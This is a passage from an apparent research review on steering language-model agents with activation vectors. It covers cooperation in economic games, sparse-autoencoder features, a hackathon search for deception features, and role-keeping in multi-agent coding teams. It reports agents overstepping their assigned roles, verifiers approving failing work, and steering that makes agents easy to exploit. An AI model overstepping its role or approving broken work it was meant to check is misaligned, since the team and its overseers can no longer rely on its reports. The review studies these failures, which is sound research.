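The expectation vectors moved these predictions further than the altruism and forgiveness vectors did, and in the intended direction. Sun and Zhang conclude that the model represents its own altruism and other people's altruism at least partly separately. The evidence is suggestive, but the expectation vectors had an advantage because the test measured predictions and they came from text containing predictions, while the altruism vector came from text about what to do.

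The distinction is important in games where cooperation pays only if the partner returns it. In the Trust Game, suppose the model sends x dollars and the partner returns a share r of the tripled sum. The model ends up with

100 − x + 3rx,

so sending money pays whenever r is more than one third. A selfish model that expects to get half back should send everything, and one that expects nothing should send nothing. An altruistic model might send money even if it expects nothing in return. The amount sent therefore cannot reveal whether a vector has made the model more generous or more trusting. The Dictator Game can help, because the recipient has no move and expectations about it are irrelevant.

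In the stag hunt from the first section, a selfish player hunts stag only if it thinks its partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Altruism lowers that threshold. If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, the two players' payoffs add up to 3 + 5p on average when the player hunts stag and 4 − p when it hunts hare. A player that cares about its partner's payoff as much as its own should therefore hunt stag whenever p is above one sixth. Optimism leaves the threshold unchanged but raises the player's estimate of p. Either kind of steering could get two hesitant players to hunt stag together. If an experimenter steers only one of them, that player may hunt alone and earn nothing. An altruist would have accepted that risk knowingly, while an optimist would have underestimated it.

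Optimism can also make coordination fail. In the overfishing game, suppose each player takes as many fish as it thinks it safely can. If both expect the other to take 50, they take 50 each and the stock survives. If steering makes both expect the other to take only 30, each takes 70, and the total of 140 destroys the stock. Altruism can cause the opposite problem, since two very generous players may leave most of the fish in the lake. Neither vector would help in the left-or-right meeting game, because each player needs to predict which side its partner will choose, not how kind the partner is.

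These are predictions from the rules of the games. Sun and Zhang did not test whether the expectation vectors change the model's own choices, which an experimenter would need to know before using them. They hope to adjust an agent's generosity and its beliefs about others independently, but that may be difficult with two vectors at once. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested pairs of trait vectors on open models and found that combinations of two steerable traits could break down, while pairs that included a trait the model already showed by default never did.

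A fixed expectation vector would also have the same weakness as a fixed agreeableness vector, because it would add as much optimism after a betrayal as after a favour.

### No partner on the other side

The other player in these games never moves. Qwen names a sum, but nobody decides whether to return or reject it. The experiments therefore have no final payoffs for the Trust Game, the Ultimatum Game or the prisoner's dilemma, and cannot show whether steering helps a pair of players. They also cannot measure exploitability over time, because the games are one-shot, and even in the repeated prisoner's dilemmas the experimenters wrote the history into the prompt.

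Sun and Zhang call this early-stage work and list other limits. They steered one small model, and GPT-4.1-mini both filtered the training replies and judged the results, so any bias it has towards certain phrases could affect both steps. Human raters, or a judge from another company, would make the ratings more credible. The amounts of money are more reliable than the ratings because extracting a number from a reply requires little judgment.

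### Gender and giving in the Dictator Game

Earlier work steers play in the Dictator Game through the player's description rather than its character. In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, first circulated in 2025, Ma (2026) wanted to control how much a variable such as gender affects a simulated person's decision. The method is intended for social scientists who run experiments on language models instead of people.

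In each game, Llama 3.1 8B received a persona and $20 that it could transfer to another player. In the prompts, Ma randomly varied the persona's gender, its age from 20 to 60, whether the model could take money as well as give it, and whether the two players would meet afterwards. Ma ran 1,000 games and discarded those in which the model miscalculated the final amounts. In the remaining 571, the model gave $10 in 65% of games and nothing in the rest.

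Framing the game as giving multiplied the odds of a gift by 2.9, and expecting to meet the recipient multiplied them by 2.3. Female personas had 1.2 times the odds of male ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Ma then built the gender vector in three steps. The first step takes the usual mean difference, subtracting the average activation for male personas from the average for female personas. Because the other factors vary at random, their effects should mostly cancel out. The second step isolates gender by projecting out the vectors for the other factors, much as Zou and colleagues remove a direction from an activation, which gives a vector v′.

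The third step uses a decision vector d, which is the difference between the activations when the model gives $10 and when it gives nothing. Ma keeps only the part of v′ that lies along d, multiplies it by a steering strength α and adds it to the activations:

h′ = h + α(⟨v′, d⟩/‖d‖²)d.

The aim was to affect the decision without changing the model's style or reasoning. But the last step, projecting onto d, undoes the isolation of the variables. For example, if the gender vector is (1, 2), the age vector is (−2, 1) and d is (2, 0), the gender and age vectors are at right angles, but their projections onto d, (1, 0) and (−2, 0), lie on the same line. The injected vector is always a multiple of d, the direction for giving $10, and only its size and sign depend on whether the experimenter started from gender, age or another variable.

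The vector should therefore shift giving for both male and female personas, but Ma measured the difference between them. Ma ran 1,000 games at each of 1,891 settings, which combined 31 layers with 61 strengths from −30 to 30. The gender difference was statistically significant in 320 settings (17%). In 315 of those, female personas were more likely to give, even though many of the settings were supposed to steer away from "female". The correlation between steering strength and the gender difference was below 0.05 in absolute value.

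In the settings where the effect was significant and positive, female personas had 1.4 to 1.9 times the odds of giving something that male personas had. If 63% of male personas gave something, which is roughly the share without steering, then 70% to 77% of female personas would. With gifts of $10, the average gap between the sexes would be 70 cents to $1.40, compared with around 50 cents before steering. Ma does not report how steering changed the average gift.

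Even this small movement may be chance. Suppose steering did nothing, and female personas always had a slight advantage of 0.17 in log-odds, a little below the 0.211 that Ma estimated without steering. With about 615 usable games per setting, sampling error alone would make roughly 16% of settings significantly positive and 0.2% significantly negative. The actual shares were 16.7% and 0.3%. The number of usable games points the same way. It varied between settings with a standard deviation of 15.3, and pure chance would give 15.4, so neither the layer nor the strength seems to have mattered. (Something did differ between the steered runs and the baseline, which had only 571 usable games.)

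Ma attributes the lack of a pattern to complex interactions inside the model and suggests that researchers can pick whichever setting produces the effect size they want. If the variation is mostly noise, a setting chosen that way will not reproduce its effect. The result is probably weak because the injected vector is small. In Ma's measurements, the gender vector is moderately aligned with the decision vector, but after its overlap with the other factors is removed, their inner product is tiny. The projected vector may therefore be so short that even multiplying it by 30 changes the model's activations only slightly.

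### The same model, steered both ways

Llama 3.1 8B can be steered in this game, so the trouble had another cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, steered the same model towards and away from giving. They compared two prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish", and built their vector from the differences in selected features of a sparse autoencoder.

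With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% of its money, well above the average of about 28% in experiments on people. Adding the vector moved its gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The results may differ from Qwen's because "selfish" is a real opposite of "generous", while several of the self-interested instructions for Qwen described ordinary prudence. The steering strengths also differed. Zhang and colleagues mostly added or subtracted the vector once, though at many layers, while Qwen's negative steering went wrong only beyond twice the average difference.

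The vector also affected the model's choices in games that were not used to build it. In the Trust Game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. To check whether the vector simply pushed numbers up or down, Zhang and colleagues applied it to three arithmetic puzzles, and the answers hardly changed.

Oddly, the unsteered model gave a stranger nearly half its money in one game but invested only a sixth of it in the other, where the recipient could send some back. Investing depends on trust as well as generosity, so the rise to 43.2% does not show which of them the vector increased.

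Results from the Ultimatum Game suggest that the vector represents something closer to fairness than to altruism. Positive steering made the model offer more when it proposed a split and raised the lowest offer it would accept when it responded. A pure altruist would accept any offer, because refusing leaves both players with nothing. A player that insists on a fair share is harder to exploit, but if an experimenter steered only the responder, it might reject an offer that the unsteered model would have taken.

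## Steering with sparse features and with directions learned from play

To build an altruism vector from contrast pairs, an experimenter has to decide what altruistic text looks like and what its opposite is. Researchers have also tried to find directions that change play by searching the features that a sparse autoencoder has already extracted from the model, or by starting from records of games.

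### From a feature to a steering vector

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation x into a much longer list of feature values, f, and then rebuilds x from that list. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature values, and λ sets how much that sum counts. The squared term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The sum charges the same price for every unit of feature value, even when the value is already small, so training drives most features to exactly zero on any given input. The few that stay active are often easier to interpret than the raw activation.

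Each feature has a decoder direction d, the vector it contributes to the rebuilt activation. To steer with the feature, researchers add a multiple of d to the residual stream, as they would with a mean-difference vector, but they don't have to label examples beforehand. They work out what the feature means afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most.

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, applied this method to the prisoner's dilemma in three small open models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The prompt presents the game as a choice between two investments, "project green" (cooperating) and "project blue" (defecting). Each partner earns $5 if both choose green and $3 if both choose blue. If they choose differently, the one who chose blue earns $7 and the other earns nothing.

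Chojnacki wrote out all 64 possible histories of three rounds and measured how likely each of the three models was to choose blue in the fourth, so no model played a whole game. Fixing the history removes a source of noise that had appeared in 250 full games with Mixtral 8x7B. Against a partner that always cooperated, Mixtral defected about 20% of the time in some games and 80% in others, although the prompt was the same and the temperature was only 0.1. Chance differences in the early rounds probably became part of the history and influenced later choices.

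### Choosing among thousands of features

Gemma 2B's autoencoder has 16,384 features. Chojnacki kept the 2,339 that were active on at least one token of the prompt, then steered with each of them in both directions on all 64 histories. This took almost 300,000 runs, which implies one strength per direction for each feature.

Chojnacki chose the steering strengths by trial and error, separately for each model, looking for values at which the probabilities of "green" and "blue" still added up to nearly 100%. For Gemma 2B, the strengths were between −10 and 8. With some unrelated features, a strength far below 1 was enough to make the model answer with a word from outside the game.

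This is a fairly weak test of whether the model still works. The prompt ends just before the name of a colour, so the model only has to produce one word, and it would pass even if it answered "green" whatever its partner had done. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos steered Llama 3 8B very hard, its choice between two moves still looked decisive, with 95% on cooperation, but its free text had collapsed into one repeated non-Latin token. Unlike Chojnacki's measure, theirs could not detect whether the model had stopped answering with either move, because they rescaled the two moves' probabilities to add up to one. An agent that has to reason or negotiate in sentences probably has a narrower range of usable steering strengths than one that only has to name a colour.

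Chojnacki also sorted features by whether they had a single meaning, judging by the tokens that activated them most and the distribution of their activation values. The distribution for a feature with one meaning usually has a second peak at high values, produced by texts about its subject, while the distribution for a feature with several meanings tends to tail off smoothly.

The table gives the average probability of defecting over the 64 histories. Without steering, this average was about 55% for both Gemma models and 70% for Llama.

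| Feature | Model | Single meaning | Feature added | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Gemma 2B | Yes | 23% | 95% |
| Blue | Gemma 2B | Yes | 80% | 4% |
| Sacrifice | Gemma 2B | No | 22% | 69% |
| Environment | Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 34% | 84% |
| Environment | Llama 3 8B | Yes | 42% | 95% |

The two colour features served as a sanity check, since making the word "green" more likely should make the model choose project green. The environment feature, which Chojnacki describes as an unexpected concept that works across model families, may have had the same effect, because "green" is a common word for environmentalism. Adding the feature probably made the word more likely without affecting how the model weighed the payoffs. Swapping the projects' colours would test this, because the environment feature should then increase defection.

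A feature for "trust", by contrast, has a single meaning that seems highly relevant to the game, yet steering with it in either direction left defection at about 50%. It also wasn't active on the prompt. So an experimenter can't tell from a feature's clear meaning whether it will change the model's choices, or why it does.

### The good-faith feature

Chojnacki's main result concerns a Llama feature that is active on text about good and bad faith, in both religion and business. Without steering, the model defected 70% of the time. Steering with the feature in one direction lowered defection to an average of 47%, a drop of 23 percentage points, and steering in the other direction raised it to an average of 75%. The paper's summary gives the reduction as 28 points, which is the difference between the two directions.

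The sign of the feature's effect is also unclear. In the main text, adding the feature gives 47% and subtracting it gives 75%, but the appendix reverses these figures. Anyone using the feature would need to check the sign, since the wrong one makes the agent defect more.

The good-faith feature has one advantage over "sacrifice", because its effect changed almost steadily with steering strength in each history, while more steering with "sacrifice" sometimes reversed the effect. But a 28-point gap isn't exceptional in a search this large, in which the most effective features changed the defection rate by more than 60 points. It would be useful to know how many features with irrelevant meanings did as well as the good-faith one, since the spread of effects across all the features is a natural control.

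An average over all 64 histories also doesn't show whom the model cooperates with. The partner has just defected in 32 of the histories, so a tit-for-tat player would defect in exactly half of the 64. With the sacrifice feature added, Gemma defected only 22% of the time. Even if all of those defections came right after the partner's, they would cover only 44% of the 32 histories, so Gemma cooperated at least 56% of the time with a partner that had just defected. The feature evidently made the model easier to exploit. For the good-faith feature, the average of 47% is compatible with anything from near-perfect reciprocity to choosing at random.

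### Looking for deception in the features

A small hackathon project used features to monitor play as well as steer it. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B played up to 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma through Ember, a Goodfire service that let users read and adjust the model's features. Each agent's prompt assigned it a strategy, such as always cooperating, always defecting or tit for tat. The experimenters then looked for active features related to deception, retaliation, collusion and similar behaviour.

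In the first games, features related to deception scored low in the cooperating agent and high in the defecting one. One labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" scored 838 in the defecting agent. These scores grew with the length of the history, and the experimenters later replaced them with average activations. They also repeated the games with different random seeds and calculated confidence intervals and effect sizes. After these changes, the contrast between the agents largely disappeared, and the deception features were active almost regardless of strategy.

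The experimenters conclude that agents playing the game systematically develop representations of deception. A simpler explanation is that the deception features respond to the prompt, in which the model is told that it has been arrested for a serious crime, that a second prisoner may betray it and that it might feel afraid. Those features should be active on such a story whether or not the agent is deceiving anyone, and an agent that always cooperates has little reason to deceive. Detecting deception would require features that distinguish deceptive agents from honest ones given the same prompt.

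The project compared three ways of steering: an instruction such as "Be more cooperative", an automatic search for relevant features, and features that the experimenters selected and strengthened manually. Features seemed to have a stronger effect than the instruction, but this was an impression from a few games. The later statistical work tested only the effect of the assigned strategies, so the comparison is unresolved.

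### A direction taken from game histories

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos derived a cooperation direction for Llama 3 8B from game histories they constructed themselves. The direction is the mean difference in layer 22 activations between contrasting histories. They tested it in two ways, and the results differed in an important respect.

When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos added the direction at three layers and at every token, the probability of cooperating fell from 39% without steering to 0.5% at a strength of −5. It rose to 51% at +5, 82% at +10 and 97% at +15. The text was still coherent at −5, but it was visibly worse by +10 and collapsed into repetition at 20 in either direction. They suggest that their findings explain why Qwen was easier to steer towards altruism than away from it, but their own model was easier to steer towards defection than towards cooperation.

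Clamping, which sets the activation's component along the direction to a chosen value c, avoided the damage. Clamping only the last token at layer 22 raised cooperation from 0% at c = −30 to 93% at c = 30, and the text stayed fluent throughout.

However, in the test prompts, the partner had defected in all fifty previous rounds. The experiment therefore measures how willing the model is to cooperate with a partner that has never cooperated, which is close to the definition of exploitability. With the game's usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the partner defects again, raising the model's cooperation from 39% to 93% cuts its expected payoff from 0.61 to 0.07 and raises the partner's from about 2.6 to 4.7.

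It is also unclear how special the direction is. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction on three new sets of histories, the new vectors were almost parallel to one another (cosines of at least 0.978) but at right angles to the original. Adding the new vectors at +10 gave cooperation rates of 12%, 18% and 46%, so two of the three pushed the model towards defection instead of cooperation. Clamping along them at c = 30 gave at most 51% cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the original direction is privileged because clamping works along it but barely works along the others.

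Their random controls weaken that conclusion. Moving the clamp from −30 to 30 changed cooperation from 79% to 11% along one random direction and from 86% to 4% along another. The sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so these two gave nearly as much control as the original direction. A third had almost no effect. The published control figures cover only the two ends of the range, so the original direction may still be unusual in how smoothly it changes cooperation. But two of the three random directions reversed the model's choice, so a clamp of 30 may be large enough that a reversal is only weak evidence that a direction is special.

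### From the prisoner's dilemma to other games

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then used the original vector, unchanged, in three other games. In their version of the stag hunt, a player who hunts hare always gets 3, while two players who hunt stag together get 4 each. Adding the cooperation vector made the model choose hare more often. They reasonably conclude that the vector must encode more than the word "Defect", but a general tendency to cooperate should have made the model choose stag more often. Two agents steered this way could end up with 3 each instead of 4, and if only one is steered, it could leave its partner to hunt stag alone.

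The vector gave no gradual control in an opera-and-football version of the concert game. It also failed in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. These results are some of the most direct evidence that a direction that controls cooperation in a social dilemma does not necessarily help agents coordinate, although they come from one model and a vector with the problems described above.

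The models often coordinated without steering. When different models played the opera game together, eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on opera, which was the first player's favourite and also the first option in the prompt. Either fact could have made it a focal point. Two copies of Qwen2.5-32B at temperature zero failed to coordinate in all 50 rounds. Both alternated between opera and football, but each chose opera when the other chose football. If just one copy had repeated a move, their choices would have matched.

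Model size is another obstacle to transfer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the two moves, as if that layer were the last. In Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, cooperation rose to between 95% and 97% in the late layers, then fell to 39%, 82% and 59%, respectively, in the final output. Models with larger falls defected more readily when they reasoned step by step, but with only three models, there is a one-in-six chance that the two rankings would match by luck. They edited only the smallest model, so the larger ones may not respond to steering in the same way.

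### Fitting the steering to the interaction

In *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*, Huh and Mohapatra derive steering from interaction trajectories, which are records of how a game between agents unfolds. The method learns latent variables, which are unrecorded quantities that help explain the trajectories. For example, one variable might represent how likely a partner is to retaliate, which would help explain what happens after a defection. The method ties these variables to the dynamics between the agents and requires them to stay consistent over time. The goal is to separate the factors behind strategic behaviour so that an experimenter can adjust each one without changing the model's weights.

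They tested the method on γ-Bench, a collection of cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive games (in which the players' interests partly conflict). In their abstract, they report "consistent improvements in social and strategic performance" across several families of open models, but give no figures. Testing on this range of games is clearly better than using only the prisoner's dilemma. But to show that the agents coordinate better, the results would need to include each player's payoff in each type of game, because an agent could raise an overall score by giving way in cooperative games and exploiting its partners in competitive ones.

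Learning from trajectories may also have the problem Poupart and colleagues found in the grid, where vectors built from activations recorded after a choice could not change that choice. Consistency over time doesn't solve this by itself, because the consequences of a choice can also be consistent.

### Labels, meaning and transfer

Learning sparse features requires no labels, but someone has to train an autoencoder for the specific model and layer. The experimenter also needs some form of label to choose a feature. Chojnacki's search ranked features by their effect on the word "blue", so it would favour any feature connected with the colours, whether or not it related to cooperation. Contrast pairs require the experimenter to specify the trait at the start, which is more work but makes this problem easier to foresee. Huh and Mohapatra's method does not rely on task-specific supervision, so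 it might suit interactions where nobody can say in advance which moves are cooperative.

A sparse feature is the easiest of these directions to interpret, since anyone can read the texts that activate it. Chojnacki argues that features with a single meaning are safer because they are less likely to bring in an unexpected concept. That seems reasonable, but an experimenter needs to know what the feature does in the game as well as what it means in ordinary text. A direction built from game histories is more closely connected to play, but whoever sorted the histories chose its name, and the stag hunt result suggests that "cooperation" overstates what the direction does.

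There is little evidence that any of them transfer. Chojnacki found the features by searching on one prompt and measured their effects on that same prompt, but describes the method as independent of the game and the prompt, and hopes that the good-faith feature will generalise to real applications. A proper test would choose the feature in one game and try it in another, with renamed moves and with partners that respond to what the agent does. Neutral names are especially important. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated six new social dilemmas with moves called "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models, which had always cooperated with their copies in the standard game, chose the cooperative move at most 39% of the time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not try steering in those games.

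## Keeping software-writing agents to their roles

A team of language models that writes software produces a program, which is easier to score as joint work than the moves in an economic game. Counting cooperative moves doesn't show whether the players would achieve anything together. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Dynamic Role Activation Steering (DRAS) to steer the members of software-writing teams towards their assigned jobs. They measured the finished programs as well as the agents' behaviour.

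### The reviewer that rewrites the code

*ChatDev* (2023) introduced a framework of the same name, in which language models fill the roles of a small software company and design, code and test software by chatting with each other. The roles include a chief executive, a chief product officer, a programmer and a code reviewer. MetaGPT is a similar framework with a product manager, an architect, a project manager and engineers. In these experiments, all the agents in a team ran on the same model, and only the instructions in their prompts assigned their roles.

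Yang and colleagues define role overstepping as an agent doing work that the instructions assign to another role. In their example, the team has to write a program that shows cultural facts, and the current draft only prints a greeting. The code reviewer's instructions tell it to give its most important comments and suggest revisions. Without steering, it points out what is missing and lists some changes, but then oversteps by writing a new version of the code itself. With steering, it makes the same criticism and only describes what the programmer should add.

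Even if it looks helpful, the rewrite leaves the team with two versions of the program, and later agents have to read both. In ChatDev running on Qwen2.5-7B, tasks with overstepping took 86% longer than tasks without it, and their quality score was 21% lower. This is only a correlation, since difficult tasks could cause both the overstepping and the poor results.

A few roles account for nearly all of the overstepping. In 2,000 preliminary tasks, ChatDev's chief executive overstepped its role in 35.7%, its product officer in 31.9% and its code reviewer in 18.5%, while no other ChatDev role exceeded 1.4%. Much of this happens before code review, while the chief executive and product officer are still discussing what to build. In MetaGPT, the product manager and the project manager were the roles that overstepped. Yang and colleagues therefore steered only these five roles.

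### A vector for the role and a probe for overstepping

The method starts with a steering vector for each role. The experimenters take a subtask and run the model on it twice, with and without the role instruction in the prompt. They record the activation at the last token of each prompt, at one layer, and average the difference over N subtasks:

v = (1/N) Σ (hₙ(with role) − hₙ(without role)).

This vector is a mean difference between prompts with and without an instruction, whereas most of the earlier vectors compared good behaviour with bad. Because the two prompts differ from the start, the vector avoids the problem from the grid. However, it captures everything the instruction changes, including any effect on the length or format of the reply.

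The second component is a linear probe, which estimates the probability p that the agent is overstepping:

p = σ(w·h + b).

Here w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The experimenters trained the probe on every overstepping reply that a role produced in the preliminary tasks and an equal number of replies that stayed in role. The probe learned to distinguish the two kinds using the activation at the last token of the reply.

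Half of the training examples were oversteps, so p is probably too high for a role that oversteps less often. The probe was also trained on finished replies, although it monitors unfinished ones. It therefore makes more sense to read p as a warning signal than as a probability.

While the agent writes, the method calculates p at every token and updates the activation:

h′ = h + αp v.

For Qwen, the steering strength α is 1.2 and the edit is made at layer 18. If p = 0.1, the update is h′ = h + 0.12v. If p = 0.9, it is h′ = h + 1.08v. With the toy numbers from the first section, h = (1, 2) and v = (1.5, 0), the activation becomes (1.18, 2) in the first case and (2.62, 2) in the second. The vector v is the average change that the role instruction makes. The instruction is already in the prompt, and the first update adds about an eighth of that change to its effect, while the second adds slightly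 more than the whole change.

The probe reads layer 18 before the edit is applied, and the edit affects only later layers, so steering can't lower p directly. The reading falls only if the model writes something different. In the reviewer example, p began to rise before the reviewer started on the new code, which would leave time to steer the model.

Steering worked best in Qwen's layers 16 to 20. The probe remained accurate in much deeper layers, where steering had little effect.

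### Results on 1,200 programs

Yang and colleagues tested both frameworks with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,200 short descriptions of software in areas such as games and education. They prepared the vectors and probes on a different set of tasks. The quality score averages three measures: completeness (the share of programs with no placeholder code), executability (the share that compile and run), and consistency (the similarity between the embeddings of the request and the code).

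The study compared DRAS with three other ways to keep agents in role. The first adds a reminder to the prompt, with one example of staying in role and one of overstepping. The second has GPT-4o check each reply and makes the agent rewrite any that overstep. The third is LoRA fine-tuning on 800 replies per role that stayed within bounds. This fine-tuning method follows *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

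These are the results for ChatDev with Qwen. The last two rows are simplified versions of DRAS.

| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Quality | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.67% | 0.755 | 341 s | 37,700 |
| Examples in the prompt | 25.92% | 0.813 | 294 s | 31,900 |
| Judge and rewrite | 15.25% | 0.811 | 461 s | 51,300 |
| LoRA | 11.50% | 0.830 | 228 s | 26,100 |
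| DRAS | 7.75% | 0.838 | 211 s | 24,300 |
| Constant steering | 5.92% | 0.821 | 207 s | 22,800 |
| On/off steering | 9.83% | 0.822 | 237 s | 27,600 |

DRAS cut the share of tasks in which agents overstepped their roles by more than four-fifths, and the team finished 1.61 times faster. Across the four combinations of framework and model, quality rose by 10% to 11% and the speed-up was at least 1.5. Checking and rewriting replies took longer than not intervening, because the agents wrote many replies twice. It also left a fair amount of overstepping, even though the checker used the same model and nearly the same prompt as the judge that produced the final figures.

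LoRA scored only 0.008 below DRAS on quality in this setting, though the gap was wider for MetaGPT with Llama (0.722 against 0.761). The methods differed more clearly in the resources needed to prepare each role. LoRA needed 45.3 GB of memory and 374 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, while DRAS needed 16.4 GB and about a ninth of the computation. The comparison may not be entirely fair to Zhou and colleagues, because the version tested here seems to omit a term in their training that rewards replies for resembling the role description. But in their experiments with Qwen, overstepping was 8.4% with the term and 10.6% without it, so the omission probably matters little.

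The quality score is less trustworthy than the overstepping rate. Half of its improvement, from 0.755 to 0.838, comes from consistency, which rose from 0.693 to 0.819. Consistency measures how closely the code resembles the request, and code can resemble a request without doing what the user asked for. The best evidence of better programs is executability, which rose from 87.1% to 95.5%, meaning that about 100 more of the 1,200 programs ran. Completeness rose from 70.2% to 74.1%, which is about the smallest change a test of this size could reliably detect. No measure checks whether the program has the requested features, and the draft that only printed a greeting could presumably have scored full marks for both completeness and executability.

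### Fewer oversteps, worse programs

Constant steering is a simplified version of DRAS that drops the probe and adds the vector at a fixed strength at every token. It produced the least overstepping of any method, but its quality score was lower than that of DRAS (0.821 against 0.838). In MetaGPT with Llama, constant steering also produced less overstepping than DRAS (6.75% against 7.83%) and lower quality (0.742 against 0.761).

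Yang and colleagues give a plausible reason. The probe sometimes misses an overstep, while constant steering can't miss one because it is applied to every reply. But constant steering also changes replies that were already fine, and it made some of them meaningless, which is a known effect of too much steering.

On/off steering uses the same probe as DRAS but adds the vector only when p exceeds 0.5. Agents overstepped their roles more with it than with DRAS, which strengthens the vector gradually as p rises. If on/off steering uses the full strength of 1.2, it adds nothing at p = 0.45 and 1.2v at p = 0.55, whereas DRAS adds 0.54v and 0.66v. DRAS therefore starts to act while the model is still drifting towards another role's work, and it disturbs the reply less when the probe's result is uncertain.

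So the probe is useful. But in the ablation, the team that kept to its roles most strictly did not write the best programs. This separates keeping to roles from program quality, which the main result does not do.

### From staying in role to working together

Dividing work into roles is a way to solve a coordination problem. In the concert game, the friends could coordinate if they had a rule about which of them gives way. ChatDev uses such a rule when it assigns each part of the work to one agent. DRAS gives each steered role its own vector, which suits a team better than making every member more helpful in the same way. If the roles fit together, keeping agents to them should help the team. The gain in working programs is some of the most direct evidence that steering language models individually can improve what they produce together.

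It's less clear that the programs improved because the agents stayed in role. Some arithmetic with the published figures suggests that something else was going on as well. Suppose overstepping were the whole reason that the affected tasks scored 21% lower. Given an average quality of 0.755 and an overstepping rate of 42.67%, the unaffected tasks must have averaged about 0.829. Removing every overstep could then raise the average only to 0.829. The steered teams reached 0.838, with some overstepping left. Similarly, the unaffected tasks would have taken about 250 seconds each, but the steered teams averaged 211. (The 21% may come from a somewhat different set of tasks, so the figures need not match exactly.)

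If this is right, steering also changed replies that would have stayed in role anyway. It may simply have made the agents write less. They used 36% fewer tokens, which accounts for most of the time saved. Shorter discussions also leave less clutter for the programmer to read, which could improve the code whether or not any agent had overstepped its role. To test this, the experimenters could have steered with a vector for brevity or told the agents to reply briefly.

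They also didn't try a random vector or the vector of a different role. Their ablations change when the role vector is added and how strongly, but not its direction. Random directions had some effect in *SteerCheck*, so the control is worth running. The layer tests are partly reassuring, because vectors built and applied in the shallow layers corrected few oversteps, which would be surprising if any disturbance were enough to correct them. A more informative control would give the code reviewer the chief executive's vector. If that worked as well as the reviewer's own, the role vectors would probably represent something general, such as following instructions more closely.

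The results for the other methods in the table are further reason to doubt a simple link between overstepping and quality. Putting two examples in the prompt achieved 48% of DRAS's reduction in overstepping but 69% of its gain in quality. Judging and rewriting removed many more oversteps than the examples did but didn't improve quality any further.

Zhou and colleagues found an even weaker link between overstepping and program quality, using the same framework and task set with Qwen2.5-7B. Their fine-tuning lowered the overstepping rate from 81% to 16%, but quality rose only from 0.677 to 0.691, and the share of programs that ran fell slightly. With Llama, overstepping fell from 62% to zero, and quality rose from 0.617 to 0.676. They judged overstepping by whether the agents ended their discussion with the required marker, so some of the cases they counted may have been formatting errors.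 That could explain why their rates started so high and why reducing them improved the programs so little.

In the DRAS experiments, GPT-4o judged whether each reply overstepped the agent's role. For each of the three ChatDev roles, Yang and colleagues judged 100 of the same replies by hand without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, and agreed with 96% to 100% of them, so the labels are probably sound. But GPT-4o was instructed to ignore whether a reply was correct, so a reviewer that approved broken code without editing it would count as keeping to its role.

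### How often role failures sink a team

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a team with three roles, using newer models and no steering. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor writes the code, and a verifier decides whether to approve it. In one condition, only the prompts assigned these roles, while in another the operating system enforced them, so that a verifier could not change the code.

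Enforcement cut the verifiers' attempts to edit code from 256 to 72, over about 150 runs in each condition. The teams passed 42.7% of tasks with prompts alone and 40.5% with enforcement, a difference well within chance. So a large drop in one kind of overstepping brought no visible benefit, though there could have been too few runs to detect a moderate one.

Locking out the verifiers was not a clean test of role adherence, because some of the overstepping moved to other roles. Cases of executors doing the planning rose from 261 to 416, and the overall share of turns that broke a role barely changed (6.4% against 6.2%). DRAS could have a similar unnoticed side effect, since Yang and colleagues counted oversteps only in the roles they steered.

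Kim and colleagues also describe failures that can happen even when every agent keeps to its role. When verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49% of the time. The planners' messages contained 79% of the crucial details in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executors' commands and their outputs. The 24% is a lower bound, because an executor can act on a detail without repeating it, but it still suggests that a lot of information was lost between roles. Steering the executor to write only code would not give it the planner's information.

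It is not settled whether these roles are worth enforcing. In one set of runs with Gemini-3 Flash, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed runs of six models on 28 tasks and found that pass rates instead fell by 11 to 12 points without the verifier. In the same data, the full team passed 36.0% of tasks and a single agent with all the information passed 31.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

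Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) classified what went wrong in 1,642 records of agent teams at work, across seven frameworks. Disobeying the assigned role made up only 1.5% of the failures. This doesn't contradict the 42.67% in the DRAS experiments, because an agent can overstep without causing the task to fail. Larger models overstepped less. In ChatDev, Cemri, Pan and colleagues counted 45 cases of role disobedience with CodeLlama-7B and 4 with the much larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Yang and colleagues found that overstepping fell from 55.9% in their smallest Qwen model to 35.8% in a model with 14 billion parameters. DRAS may therefore have less to correct in current frontier models, although the verifiers' 256 attempts to edit code show that newer models still overstep.

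Cemri, Pan and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev. Prompts that enforced the roles raised its success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%, and changing how the agents were connected raised it to 40.6%. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Still, DRAS could not make the second repair, because DRAS takes the designers' division of labour as given.

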